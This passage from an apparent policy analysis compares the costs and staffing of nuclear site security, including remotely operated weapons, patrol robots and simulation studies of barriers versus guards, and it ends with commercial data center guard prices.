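The weapons program is now adding high-security operations. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities*, part of the 2027 budget request, sets a goal of being able to make 80 plutonium pits a year as close to 2030 as possible. Savannah River, which POGO wanted to empty to save $460 million, is to get a new pit plant. GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Projects* (2023) describes a plan to convert an unfinished 400,000-square-foot nuclear building there into a plant with its own security infrastructure and training center, to make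 at least 50 pits a year from 2036.

Supporters of consolidation can still influence where pit work goes. Building the pit plant at Savannah River keeps NNSA at five high-security sites, and the plant can share instructors and managers with the existing protective force. Doing all the pit work at Los Alamos would avoid the need for guard posts at a second production site, but it would leave the country without a backup if the laboratory had to stop production.

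The cost of the new posts may also mask the savings from the earlier removals. A hypothetical 30 round-the-clock posts at the pit plant would cost $38 million to $48 million a year at the full average cost, about as much as NNSA expected to save each year by clearing Livermore.

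## The case for remotely operated weapons and patrol robots

A site that has to keep its nuclear material, and so can't cut guard posts by shipping it away, may be able to cut some with remotely operated weapons, which an officer fires from a control room. Unlike walls, these weapons can help defeat intruders, so they could in principle replace some of the officers a site needs for the fight itself. Patrol robots have the narrower purpose of reducing the hours officers spend driving around looking for intruders.

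### How one operator covers several positions

A remotely operated weapon system consists of a gun on a motorized mount, cameras and other sights, a protected communications link, and a control station. The operator watches the camera feed, aims the gun and decides whether to fire. *Complete Evaluation of ION Cost Reduction Opportunities for LWRS Pathways* (Remer, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which the guns share a standalone network and an operator can switch from one to another in seconds.

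Suppose a site has four positions that each need an officer around the clock. If it installs a remotely operated gun at each position and controls all four from a single station, it needs to staff one post instead of four. Each post costs $864,000 a year in pay and benefits, so the site saves about $2.6 million a year.

The saving depends on how many people the control station needs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* advertises "One Operator, Multiple Weapons". But an earlier Sandia article, *Remotely controlled guns guarding Y-12 high-security sites*, says operation requires two people for safety.

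| Positions the guns cover | Posts saved with one operator | Posts saved with two operators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |

A site could do better if someone already on duty in the alarm station operated the guns. But that person's main job is to assess alarms, and an attack would probably set off many of them.

Remotely operated guns suit observation towers and similar positions, where an officer mostly watches and waits. GAO counted 802 officers in the fixed-post grade in 2008. At four or five officers to a post, they would have filled 160 to 200 round-the-clock posts across six sites. That is a rough upper limit on the number of posts where the guns could have been used, because only some would have been suitable.

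### The deployment at Y-12

Precision Remotes, a California company, invented the system that Sandia adapted for DOE. Sandia tested it against mock adversaries and in computer simulations. In many of the simulations, the weapons improved operators' accuracy and delayed the attackers, which gave the human responders a better chance.

In about 2005, after three years of testing, Y-12 became the first site in the weapons complex to install the system. Jerry Paul, then NNSA's principal deputy administrator, called it "a force multiplier" rather than a replacement for guards, according to American City & County's *Remote Weapons System Deployed At Oak Ridge Nuclear Plant*.

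Neither Sandia nor NNSA has published what Y-12 paid for the guns, how many it bought or how many posts it closed. The little public evidence on staffing does not suggest a large saving. About two years after the deployment, Y-12's guards were still working the long weeks that POGO reported during the Pantex strike. This is weak evidence, because they might have worked even longer without the guns, but the site was clearly still short of officers.

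### What a system costs

The closest public prices are for guns mounted on military vehicles. StrategyPage's *Armor* (2007) reported that the US Army had ordered 6,500 Protector weapon stations, made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg, at $208,000 each. Army Guide lists a 2011 American order for 1,341 stations at $89,787 each. The two orders may have covered different equipment, so they do not show that the price fell.

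Even the higher price, roughly $330,000 in today's money, is less than five months of pay and benefits for one round-the-clock post. If the mount were the only expense, almost any gun that replaced a post would save money.

A remotely operated weapon mount built for the military is not ready for use at a nuclear site. Sandia found that the military systems lacked the safety design that other security uses require, so it developed a new control system. Yadav and colleagues write that designers also have to deal with stricter safety requirements, a wider range of possible failures and the risk of collateral damage.

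Remer (2022) estimates in *Integrated Operations for Nuclear Business Operation Model Analysis and Industry Validation* that remotely operated weapons for a typical two-reactor plant would cost $5.5 million to $8 million to buy and $250,000 to $500,000 a year to run. The purchase cost would cover 16 to 24 of the Army's mounts at the higher price. Remer does not give the number of guns, but most of the money probably goes to the control station, network, installation and safety work.

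Remer prices a full-time employee at $163,000 a year. If the plant raises money at 10 percent and uses the system for 30 years, it has to eliminate five to eight jobs, or one to two round-the-clock posts, to break even. If pay rises by 3 percent a year, as Remer assumes, four to six jobs are enough. At a 3 percent discount rate, an NNSA site that removed one post would save money at the low cost estimate and lose slightly at the high one. Removing two posts would cover the cost at either estimate.

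That seems achievable if the guns cover four positions and need two operators. However, Remer and colleagues were much more cautious in 2023, suggesting that the weapons might replace "a minimum of one officer". Saving only one officer's $163,000 would not cover even the low estimate of yearly running costs, so the plant would lose money every year it used the system.

### The Nevada patrol robots

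In 2010, NNSA was starting to use three robots to patrol remote parts of the Nevada National Security Site, formerly the Nevada Test Site. Route Fifty's *Robots guard nuclear test site* describes vehicles that drive random routes and send video to a central command center. They can also read electronic tags to check locks and gates. When a robot finds something suspicious, an operator takes over and can talk to an intruder through the robot's speaker. The robots therefore handle surveillance, but officers still have to respond.

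Route Fifty reported that NNSA expected "each" robot to save $6 million in infrastructure and $1 million a year in maintenance and personnel. For the three robots, that would be $18 million in infrastructure plus $3 million a year. These totals look too high, because a second robot in the same area would not save the cost of fixed cameras and sensors again. The per-robot figure makes sense only if each robot patrolled a separate area where NNSA would otherwise have installed that equipment.

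The yearly saving is also large for a single robot. Based on GAO's figures for 2008, a round-the-clock post cost between $750,000 and $950,000 a year, including training and equipment. To save $1 million a year after the cost of upkeep and its share of an operator, each robot would have had to replace at least one whole post. Although the published wording is per robot, a cautious planner should treat $6 million and $1 million a year as the saving for the whole system.

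Both figures were forecasts. Only one robot was running, and NNSA planned to deploy the other two within six months. It has not published patrol hours from before and after deployment, so the actual saving is unknown.

Nevada was also an unusually good place to try the idea. The site covers more than 1,360 square miles, and one person at a screen can watch far more of it than one person in a truck. The Defense Department had paid for the Army's development of the robots, which began as a concept in 1993, so NNSA did not have to recover that cost. A power plant has much less ground to patrol, but companies still see a market there. World Nuclear News' *The Nuclear Company launches nuclear-specific security platform* describes a new product that combines drones and robots with AI monitoring, though its launch is not yet evidence of savings.

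### Research at commercial reactors

Security staff make up nearly 20 percent of the workforce at several American nuclear plants, according to *Methodology for Risk Informed Assessment of Physical Security Compensatory Measures* (Yadav, 2026). Sandia and Idaho National Laboratories have been studying remotely operated weapons as one way to reduce that share, under a DOE program that helps existing reactors stay in business.

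In April 2022, Osborn (2022), in *Physical Security Pathway*, listed the power companies Xcel Energy, Entergy and Constellation as partners. The program aimed to support a deployment at one or more sites within three years, and Osborn expected the weapons to reduce the size of response forces. Two years later, Byrum (2024), in *Physical Security Pathway*, reported that researchers had modeled the system at two plants, River Bend in Louisiana and Monticello in Minnesota. The program still aimed to support a deployment at one or more sites within three years. Neither Osborn nor Byrum says how many posts could be cut based on the modeling.

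As of December 2026, no American power company has publicly reported installing a system. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's *Advanced Security Technologies* lists deployment at "a minimum of one site" among its planned accomplishments. The program's *Physical Security* lists reports through September 2025, and none is about an installation. Plants keep their security plans secret, so one could have installed a system quietly, but the program would have good reason to announce a deployment because it has made one a public goal.

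The cost research is not much more encouraging. Remer modeled remote weapons as part of a package of seven measures that also included sensors, barriers and faster searches. The package would eliminate 10 to 30 jobs and had a 52 percent chance of making money. The middle result was a gain of only $1.3 million, within a range from a $45 million loss to a $75 million gain.

These results are uncertain partly because Remer's team had to estimate the inputs, as few power companies could describe their experience with the equipment. The stated minimum purchase cost for the package, $16 million, is also below the $19 million total for its individual items. An error of a few million dollars matters because the result is so close to break-even. The model does not show whether the weapons raise or lower the value of the package, so a plant would need to price them separately.

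Federal rules also limit the saving. Idaho National Laboratory cites an NRC requirement for at least ten armed responders at a power plant. However well they perform, remote weapons could therefore replace at most ten responders at a plant that keeps 20 on duty, and only two at a plant that keeps 12. Osborn's short-term goal was to let plants operate closer to the minimum, while Yadav and colleagues hoped that research would eventually justify lowering it. In June 2026, the NRC proposed requiring results instead of prescribed measures. If the final rule gives plants credit for remote weapons, this change could affect the weapons' value more than a lower purchase price would.

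### Maintenance and the control link

If a gun is out of service for 2 percent of the year, officers have to cover 175 hours, which would cost only about $15,000 at the Pantex overtime rate in today's money. It is harder to have a qualified officer free at short notice, or several if the fault is in the control station. A site can use officers who are training or patrolling, but it would lose much of the saving if it kept extra people on every shift just to cover outages.

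Routine upkeep may cost more than the 5 to 6 percent of the purchase cost that Remer expects each year. At the 10 percent that Middleton and colleagues assumed for electronics, the yearly cost would be $550,000 to $800,000, and a plant would have to eliminate seven to ten jobs to break even, assuming no growth in pay. Operators also need practice. Sandia's system includes a training simulator, a separate trainer for live-fire ranges and another for maintenance staff.

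Cyber security is a more basic concern, because the link carries commands to a loaded gun. Supporters answer that a standalone network does not need to connect to the plant's office computers or the internet. This reduces the risk, but the site still has to protect the network and satisfy its regulator. Osborn's plan included preparing a cyber security case for the NRC to review. The cost of that work is fixed, so it is easier to justify for a system that covers many positions, or for a company that can use the same design at several plants.

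### Lethal force and the regulator

In the systems that Sandia describes, a person decides whom to shoot, though public discussion of these weapons can give the impression that a machine does. Steve Scott, a Sandia manager, argued that an operator out of the line of fire is under less stress and so makes better decisions. This is plausible, but Sandia's article reports measurements only of accuracy, not of decisions to fire. An operator also depends on what the cameras show, while an officer on the spot can look around and speak to people directly.

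Requiring two people is a sensible safeguard against an accidental or unjustified shot, but it reduces the number of posts saved by one. Sandia also reports that a Defense Department safety review board approved its control system. That approval does not decide the question for DOE or the NRC, and in April 2024 Byrum said a safety standard for remote weapons was still in progress.

A private plant faces some questions that a government site does not. It needs special legal authority to have automatic guns. In its analysis of the enhanced weapons rule, the NRC treats this authority as optional for each site. A semi-automatic rifle may not require it. The NRC would also have to decide whether an operator in a control room counts as one of the ten armed responders, and how to score a remote gun in a mock attack where nobody fires live ammunition. The program has been collecting human performance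 data to help with the exercises. Until the NRC settles these points, a plant that buys the weapons cannot be sure it will be allowed to remove any posts.

### Whether the guns replace posts or add to them

"Force multiplier" can mean the same protection with fewer officers or more protection with the same number. Paul clearly meant more protection in 2005, while Osborn expected fewer officers. The same equipment can therefore lower the budget or raise it. In the example with four positions and two operators, closing the four posts saves $1.7 million a year. Keeping them open and adding the operators costs an extra $1.7 million a year, on top of the price of the guns.

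Managers are understandably reluctant to close posts the day the guns arrive, because their officers have barely used the equipment. Osborn's plan called for evaluating a four-stage deployment. A gradual approach is sensible, but each stage in which officers and guns overlap delays the saving. If the overlap lasts two years, a site that expected to save $1.7 million a year gives up $3.4 million and also pays for the operators.

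Adding guns can still save money compared with hiring more officers. Y-12 installed its system when DOE had just adopted a tougher design basis threat, and the alternative may have been a larger guard force. In that case, the guns could have made new posts unnecessary without closing any old ones. To check this, NNSA would have to publish the number of officers Y-12 expected to need without the guns.

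## Does more delay reduce the number of guards?

No American nuclear site seems to have published how many guards it had before and after building a barrier. The best public evidence on whether more delay reduces the number of guards therefore comes from studies that simulate attacks on power reactors. DOE paid for these studies partly because reactors were struggling financially. In 2019, Yadav and colleagues put physical security at about 10 percent of a plant's operating and maintenance cost. They also cited an earlier study in which 63 of 79 plants had lost money in 2016.

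Operation and maintenance make up about 70 percent of a plant's operating spending, so security comes to about 7 percent. Christian, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *A Dynamic Risk Framework for the Optimization of Physical Security Posture*, also give 7 percent, but as a share of the cost of generating power, and attribute half of it to labor. A plant that cut its security labor by a fifth would therefore lower its generating cost by about 0.7 percent, a modest saving that might matter to a plant close to breaking even.

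### Sandia's two designs for a small reactor

In *U.S. Domestic Small Modular Reactor Security by Design*, Evans, Parks and colleagues (2021) tested whether a plant could rely on armed responders who wait offsite and travel in after an alarm, provided the building delays attackers long enough. They took a hypothetical plant with four small reactors and added walls, hardened doors, and machines that dispense fog and slippery agents. They then simulated attacks by four to eight people with the responders 30 or 60 minutes away. Against up to six attackers, the offsite force succeeded 78 or 95 percent of the time, depending on the type of attack.

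In April 2025, Evans and McCullough redesigned the same plant with the responders back on site. They removed many of the delay features, moved the offices out of the protected area and added an upper floor from which officers could fire through protected ports in the walls. They also estimated equipment costs and staffing for both designs.

| | Heavy delay, offsite response | Less delay, onsite response |
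|---|---|---|
| Supervisors and team leaders on shift | 3 | 3 |
| Alarm station operators on shift | 2 | 2 |
| Officers for searches, escorts and checks | 4 | 3 |
| Armed responders on shift | 10 | 4 |
| Total on shift | 19 | 12 |
| Full-time equivalents | 76 | 48 |
| Security equipment | $5.98 million, without reinforced concrete | $6.66 million |

The design with more delay needed 28 more full-time employees, and six of its seven extra positions were armed responders. Evans and McCullough concluded that offsite response produced no savings.

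The extra responders were necessary because the attackers could be holding the building by the time officers arrived. Officers who are already in protected positions when an attack starts can make the attackers come to them, whereas officers who arrive half an hour later may find the attackers inside, in good positions of their own. The barriers can also get in the officers' way. Evans and colleagues had warned in 2021 that responders might need a separate entrance because fog and slippery agents could hinder them. In the standard model, the delay raised the probability of interruption but lowered each officer's chance of winning the fight.

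The onsite design's equipment costs about $682,000 more than the offsite design's. If each job costs $90,000 a year, as Middleton and colleagues assumed for a reactor, eliminating 28 jobs saves $2.52 million a year. Those savings would cover the difference in a little over three months, or within ten months if installation tripled it. Evans and McCullough's tables show a reduction of 28 jobs, but their text gives 24. Eliminating 24 would cover the $682,000 in just under four months. Including the offsite design's concrete would shorten the payback or eliminate the difference.

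The plant's four reactors produce 196 megawatts. If they run 90 percent of the time, security staff cost about $4.43 per megawatt-hour in the offsite design and $2.80 in the onsite one. The staffing estimates assume four employees for each position, which is probably too few. With 4.7 employees per position, the offsite design would need about 89 employees and the onsite design about 56, and the gap would widen to 33.

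Most of the extra money pays for better positions for the officers, so the quick payback is not evidence for buying barriers. The 38 gun ports cost about $590,000. Evans and McCullough had first tried armored enclosures at the building's corners, which would have cost over $8 million more. Officers in those enclosures defeated a team of five attackers but lost to a team of eight, while officers using the gun ports defeated both.

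### How far to trust the comparison

The difference of six armed responders is less certain than it looks because nobody tested offsite teams of different sizes to find out how many people were needed. Evans and McCullough infer from the simulated casualties that the team might need more than four, but that leaves a wide range between four and ten.

The two designs also went through different tests. In 2021, the researchers simulated each attack 100 times from start to finish. By 2025 the software no longer supported that kind of analysis, so experts played through the attacks in a two-day tabletop exercise and simulated only the individual fights 100 times. They redesigned the building after it failed on the first day, and they report only two attacks on the final version, neither of which involved drones.

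The comparison does not isolate the effect of delay, because the 2025 plant also had a smaller underground area, different backup cooling and fewer places to protect. Some of the staff reduction may come from this simpler layout, which could have helped an offsite force as well. The equipment prices are hypothetical. The comparison is still useful evidence that a large investment in delay can fail to reduce the guard force.

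The result also depends on who pays for the offsite team. Evans and McCullough count all ten responders as full-time staff of one plant. If several plants shared the team, each would need 36 employees of its own plus an equal share of the 40 responder jobs.

| Plants sharing the offsite team | Full-time equivalents per plant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76 |
| 2 | 56 |
| 3 | about 49 |
| 4 | 46 |

Four plants would have to share the offsite team before that design needed fewer people than the 48 in the onsite design. All four would have to be close to the team's base, and the team could defend only one plant at a time.

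Relying on local police could still cost a plant money, even though taxpayers already employ them, because the plant would need some guarantee that they would come. Evans and McCullough expect that police might charge an hourly rate for officers who stay available around the clock. The plant would also have to train them and include them in its exercises. NRC draft guidance recommends agreements with at least two police agencies, each able to defeat the attack on its own. For contract responders, it recommends housing the team in at least two separate places. Every offsite arrangement would need quarterly drills and a yearly force-on-force exercise.

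### What happens when only the number of responders changes

*U.S. Domestic Security-by-Design* (Evans, 2023), an earlier Sandia study, gives a cleaner test of how much each officer matters. It covers a hypothetical microreactor, a very small power plant, with two to four responders in bullet-resistant enclosures inside the building or four in towers outside. The table gives system effectiveness as a percentage.

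| Responders | Against 4 attackers | Against 6 attackers | Against 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four inside | 99 | 98 | 92 |
| Three inside | 97 | 89 | 78 |
| Two inside | 94 | 81 | 59 |
| Four in towers | 99 | 89 | 77 |

Cutting the inside team from four officers to two lowers effectiveness by only 5 points against four attackers, but by 33 points against eight. Whether a plant can manage with fewer officers therefore depends heavily on the attack its regulator tells it to plan for. Small differences between these scores mean little. For example, three officers did slightly better against seven attackers than against six, presumably by chance.

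The officers' location mattered about as much as adding one officer. Four officers in towers did no better against six or eight attackers than three inside the building. Evans assumed 4.7 employees per post, so needing one fewer responder on duty saves about $423,000 a year at $90,000 per job. Over 30 years at a 5 percent discount rate, those savings have a present value of $6.5 million, which a designer could in principle spend on better positions.

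This does use construction money to reduce the number of guards, but it works by making each officer more effective, not by slowing the attackers. The payroll is also still substantial. The microreactor with four inside responders needed 61.1 full-time employees, and a somewhat larger hypothetical plant in the same study needed 65.8. Both numbers are small compared with the guard force of an ordinary nuclear plant, but Evans thought the microreactor's staffing might have to fall further for such plants to be viable.

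### Idaho's search for posts that a plant could remove

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory started with an existing guard force and removed posts one at a time until the plant became less safe than before.

Their method depends on a change in how analysts define failure. A conventional analysis treats a plant's security as having failed as soon as attackers disable a certain set of equipment. But a reactor takes time to overheat, and its operators may be able to restore cooling before the core is damaged. Yadav, Christian and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants*, write the risk from an attack as

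Risk = L<sub>A</sub> × (1 − P<sub>E</sub>) × C,

where L<sub>A</sub> is the likelihood of an attack, P<sub>E</sub> is system effectiveness, and C is the consequence of a successful attack. Guards raise P<sub>E</sub>, while backup cooling reduces the consequence. Suppose guards defeat 95 percent of attacks, and every successful attack damages the core. If backup pumps could prevent damage in half of those cases, the guards would need to defeat only 90 percent of attacks to keep the chance of damage at 5 percent.

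Christian and colleagues applied this idea to a hypothetical plant called Lone Pine, which instructors use for security training. They simulated four types of attack, 500 times each. The plant could use the kind of portable pumps and generators that reactors keep for floods, earthquakes and other natural disasters. From the results, the researchers calculated the chance that at least one attack would damage the core if attackers tried each type once. The portable equipment reduced that chance from 17.8 percent to 0.6 percent.

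The researchers then looked for guard posts that this improvement made unnecessary. They used a stronger attacking force, because the normal one rarely got far enough to test the inner posts. For each post, they counted how many attackers its officer stopped, giving more weight to the types of attack that contributed most to the total risk. They removed the lowest-scoring post, reran the simulation and repeated the process. The risk was still below its original level after they removed four posts, but rose above it when they removed a fifth post. At Middleton and colleagues' figure of $450,000 a year per post, removing four would save $1.8 million a year.

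Christian and colleagues found that cutting guard posts made the protective force less likely to stop the attackers, but that backup cooling kept the risk of core damage the same. No new walls or doors contributed to this result.

The same approach would not work against plutonium theft, because a pump cannot recover stolen material. This limits how far the result applies to the weapons complex, where theft is one of the main concerns.

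### Testing the idea on a working plant

In *Plant-Specific Model and Data Analysis using Dynamic Security Modeling and Simulation* (2023), Prescott, Christian and colleagues repeated the exercise with the security model of a real, unnamed plant. The portable equipment was less useful there than at Lone Pine. It clearly helped in two of six attack scenarios. In two others, it would have helped if the plant had kept it closer, and in the remaining two it needed better protection.

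The plant's staff suggested buying a separate pump for security emergencies. The researchers modeled it inside the protected area, with delay features to make the pump harder to sabotage. They found that the plant could then remove 22 percent of its guard posts without increasing the risk of core damage. They did not rearrange the remaining posts, though doing so might have allowed further cuts.

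The benefit of the pump and other emergency measures varied widely between attacks. The researchers deliberately exaggerated the attackers' strength so that even the inner posts would see some fighting. In one of these exaggerated attacks, the measures reduced the chance of core damage from 51.2 percent to 4 percent, but in another they reduced it only from 26.4 percent to 25.2 percent. An average over all attacks would not show for which ones the plant still needs its officers.

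This is the most direct public estimate of how many posts a real plant could remove. Delay contributes to the reduction because the barriers protect a pump that makes the posts unnecessary. A plant that bought the barriers without the pump would have no reason to expect the same reduction.

Prescott and colleagues had not yet compared the savings with the cost of the pump, extra barriers, training, engineering and regulatory work. At a hypothetical plant with 20 posts, a 22 percent cut would remove four whole posts and save $1.8 million a year. If the plant raises money at 10 percent, it could spend up to about $17 million on all these measures and still break even over 30 years, not counting maintenance.

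The NRC requires at least ten armed responders, so a plant would need at least 13 posts to make the full cut of three, even if every post counted toward that minimum. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticizes the NRC's proposal for more flexible rules as a way to save reactor owners money.

### Whether the spare protection is real

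Some of the apparent room to cut guards comes from better calculations. *Risk-informed Physical Security Using Dynamic Force-on-Force Modelling Tools*, a 2019 Idaho conference paper, reports a 21 percent gain in effectiveness at a hypothetical plant, with the same guards and barriers, after researchers replaced fixed assumptions with a more realistic simulation.

Supporters of guard reductions can reasonably argue that a plant should not keep paying for extra officers because of an error in an old model. But if the plant removes officers until its score under the new model matches its old score, it will have less protection than before. The old model's caution may also have covered risks that neither model included.

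The choice of software also adds uncertainty. American plants typically use one of two commercial simulation programs. A 2025 comparison listed among the Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's reports found that the two gave similar overall outcomes but sometimes very different estimates of how long an attack would take. Those estimates matter for the Idaho method because the value of a backup pump depends on whether operators can start it in time. Two plants with similar defenses but different software could therefore get different answers about how many posts to remove.

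Sandia National Laboratories (2025) calculated the guard force's effectiveness against several attacks in a pilot study at the Monticello plant. Such a score would let a plant compare a proposed barrier with an existing guard post on the same scale. The economics have received less attention. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's list of physical security reports includes only one cost-benefit analysis, from 2020.

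### The 2012 intrusion at Y-12

In simulations, security equipment usually works, or fails at a rate the analyst has chosen. Real equipment can perform worse, as it did at the Y-12 plant. On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through the plant's fences and reached the outside wall of its uranium storage building, but they did not get inside.

DOE's inspector general reported the following month that an important camera at Y-12 had been broken for about six months and that the site had a backlog of other security repairs. Officers had also become used to frequent false alarms. The site relied too heavily on compensatory measures, such as extra patrols, instead of fixing the equipment promptly.

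These substitutes can use up much of the money that equipment is supposed to save. Posting one extra officer around the clock for six months takes 4,380 hours of cover. At the Pantex overtime rate in today's money, that costs about $372,000, or 43 percent of the $864,000 a year that an NNSA site saves in pay and benefits by removing a post. If the fault requires two extra officers, the cost rises to about $745,000, or 86 percent of the annual saving.

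False alarms also take up officers' time. If a fence produces 100 a day and each takes one officer five minutes to resolve, they use more than 3,000 hours a year, about a third of the work of a round-the-clock post. The greater danger is that operators stop taking alarms seriously. If an operator ignores the first alarm, any delay the barriers provide before the next one is wasted.

Y-12's contracts made the problem harder to manage because one company ran the plant and maintained the security equipment, while another supplied the guards. When cameras broke, the company responsible for repairing them did not have to find officers to cover for them. A site that replaces guard posts with equipment needs someone to manage both the guard and equipment budgets after construction as well as before it.

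Plain concrete is less vulnerable to this kind of neglect, but fog machines and similar devices need regular testing, as Evans and colleagues noted in 2021. So do the alarms that give any barrier its value. Idaho National Laboratory cites an NRC requirement to test a power plant's intrusion alarms at least every seven days. If two officers each spent four hours a week on those tests, they would use 416 hours a year, or about 5 percent of the hours needed to staff one post around the clock. Such routine upkeep costs little compared with six months of extra patrols.

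### When delay replaces officers

Delay is most likely to replace a guard post at a large site that already employs enough officers elsewhere. The auditors' comparison of the two storage designs at Y-12 is consistent with this. Sandia's small reactor had no other officers to draw on, so its owner had to pay for the offsite team as well as the barriers.

The number of officers a new barrier can replace also depends on how much delay the site already has. Suppose a site has a 90 percent chance of interrupting an attack, and a new barrier raises it to 99 percent. As a rough illustration, Evans's microreactor scores can stand in for the officers' chance of winning once they arrive. Against six attackers, four officers with the old barrier give an effectiveness of 0.90 × 0.98, or 0.88. Three officers with the new barrier give 0.99 × 0.89, also 0.88, so the new barrier replaces one officer on each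 shift.

Against eight attackers, the same exchange lowers effectiveness. Four officers with the old barrier give 0.90 × 0.92, or 0.83, while three with the new one give 0.99 × 0.78, or 0.77. Keeping all four officers and adding the new barrier raises effectiveness to 0.91, so in this case the barrier is worth buying only as an addition to the officers. In either case, a site that already interrupts 99 percent of attacks gains almost nothing from more delay, and any extra money is better spent on helping its officers win.

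Even if delay barriers made all four armed responders on shift unnecessary, the plant in Sandia's onsite design would still need 32 of its 48 security employees. Eight of the 12 people on shift supervise, monitor alarms, or carry out searches and checks. Reducing the number of those jobs requires other measures, such as fewer gates, faster searches or fewer people entering the protected area.

A site that replaces an officer with a barrier should also plan for a tougher design basis threat. In the example above, if the threat rose from six attackers to eight, the site would have to restore the post it had removed, which takes 4.7 new employees.

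## What commercial data centers pay for guards and what protection they buy

A nuclear site must be able to defeat the attackers in its design basis threat, whatever that costs. Commercial data centers have no such official threat to plan for. Their owners mostly set their own security requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Price can therefore affect how much protection a data center has, as well as how it provides that protection.

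### What a large data center normally buys

A large data center usually has a gated fence, cameras, and doors that open with a keycard or a biometric check. Guards admit visitors, watch the cameras and patrol. Most of them are unarmed and work for a contractor, and the site relies on the police for an armed response. Sandia's design for a small reactor also relied on offsite responders, but it had much more engineered delay than an ordinary data center has.

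Operators do not publish how many guards they use, how many are armed, or what they cost. The closest public figure is the share of construction budgets that goes to physical security. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025) puts it at 5 percent or less, and sometimes below 1 percent when the largest companies build at scale. An older rule of thumb was 1 to 1.5 percent. Dunton wrote the paper for the Security Industry Association, whose members sell security equipment and benefit if customers think their budgets are too small. The percentages also exclude guards' wages, which are an operating cost, so they can't be used to compare a data center's spending on guards and barriers.

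Dunton describes responsibility being divided much as it is in the weapons complex. Fences and gates usually belong to the construction contract, while cameras, locks and alarms belong to the security contract, and often nobody is in charge of making them work together. Some perimeter systems are not ready when the data center opens, so the owner relies on temporary measures. Many campuses also open one building while crews are still building the next, which brings construction workers close to live equipment.

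The TechRadar opinion article *We're building the most critical infrastructure of our lifetimes* argues that the greatest risk is in new AI buildings, where a developer can reduce physical security to meet a budget or deadline without anyone objecting. Dunton also finds that security is often the first item cut when money is short, but data centers cut it less often than other industries because doing so can cause trouble with auditors.

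### What certifications require

Auditors check data centers against published standards, and customers often want to see the results. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a data center that trains advanced AI models. These standards include ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security; SOC 2, a type of audit report on a company's controls; and SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

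The foundation concludes that these standards work well for ordinary data centers but were not designed for AI training. Most of the gaps it identifies concern networks, hardware suppliers and copies of the model. On physical security, it finds that attacks on the building and its equipment matter more when the adversary is a capable state. It also finds that, outside classified facilities, current standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, the signals that electronic equipment gives off.

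NIST's SP 800-53 lets an organization control its entrances with guards, devices or both. It lists round-the-clock guards and physical barriers as optional additions, and NIST includes neither in even its high-impact baseline, the set of controls it recommends as a starting point. An operator could in principle meet that baseline with good locks, alarms and someone to respond, without staffing a guard post overnight.

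ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 also leave much of the choice of controls to the company. An auditor checks whether the controls are suitable and whether the company follows them, but does not stage a mock attack like those at nuclear plants. A certificate is therefore useful evidence of good management but weak evidence that the data center could stop a particular group of attackers.

Newer guidance does not yet fill this gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and the staff to a separate effort. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* covers physical security but sets no minimum number of guards. It advises owners to base spending on a formal risk assessment and to avoid locations that would need "excessive or cost prohibitive compensating measures".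 It also advises that if two measures protect equally well and cost the same over their lives, the owner should choose the one that disrupts operations less. That rule will rarely settle the choice between a stronger fence and a search at the gate, because only the search can catch an employee leaving with stolen hardware.

### The price of a commercial post

The median American security guard earned $18.28 an hour in 2025, and the best-paid tenth earned at least $28.29, according to official wage data on O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. At the median wage, keeping one guard on post around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, costs about $160,000 in wages. The full cost is higher because it also includes benefits, leave, training, supervision and the contractor's profit.

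Contract prices include those costs. The contractor charges for each hour a guard is on duty and must cover absences, so the buyer can multiply the hourly price by the 8,760 hours in a year without adding a staffing factor. Two public contracts give a range of prices. Paragon Systems' *Federal Supply Schedule FSS Price List* (2025) sets prices for federal agencies, including those for the year from November 2026. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Notification of Statewide Contract* (2023) lists what three companies charged public agencies until February 2024. The table uses the central Missouri prices of the two companies that charge the same day and night.

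| Type of guard | Price per hour | Cost of a round-the-clock post |
|---|---|---|
| Median wage only, 2025 | $18.28 | $160,000 |
| Missouri, unarmed | $23.91 to $26.27 | $209,000 to $230,000 |
| Missouri, armed | $27.81 to $29.12 | $244,000 to $255,000 |
| Paragon, basic unarmed grade | $42.34 | $371,000 |
| Paragon, armed, in Culpeper, Virginia | $65.75 | $576,000 |
| Paragon, armed, general price | $81.73 | $716,000 |
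| NNSA officer, upper estimate | $143 to $179 | $1.25 to $1.6 million |

Missouri's third company charged the least for an unarmed guard on weekdays, $21.41 an hour, but $29.98 at night, on weekends and on holidays. If the lower rate applies to 2,080 hours a year, a round-the-clock post costs about $245,000 a year, more than at either of the other two companies, so comparing weekday rates alone would mislead a buyer who needs year-round coverage.

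Arming a guard adds relatively little to the price. In Missouri, an armed guard cost 11 to 21 percent more than an unarmed one from the same company. Paragon's armed price is nearly twice its basic unarmed price, but most of that difference comes from the guard's grade. The basic guard mainly observes and reports, while the higher-grade guard has specialized training and decides when to intervene. An unarmed guard of the higher grade costs $79.76 an hour, only 2.4 percent less than an armed one. So price alone doesn't explain why most data center guards are unarmed. Owners may worry more about liability, or doubt that a single armed guard could do much against a team of attackers.

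Federal spending gives a rough check on these prices. The Federal Protective Service, which protects government buildings, spent nearly $1.7 billion on contract guards in fiscal 2024, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* (2024). GAO counts about 13,000 of these guards, so each cost about $130,000. With four to five guards per post, a round-the-clock post would have cost $520,000 to $650,000, in the same range as Paragon's price in Culpeper. If many of the guards work part time, the cost per post is higher.

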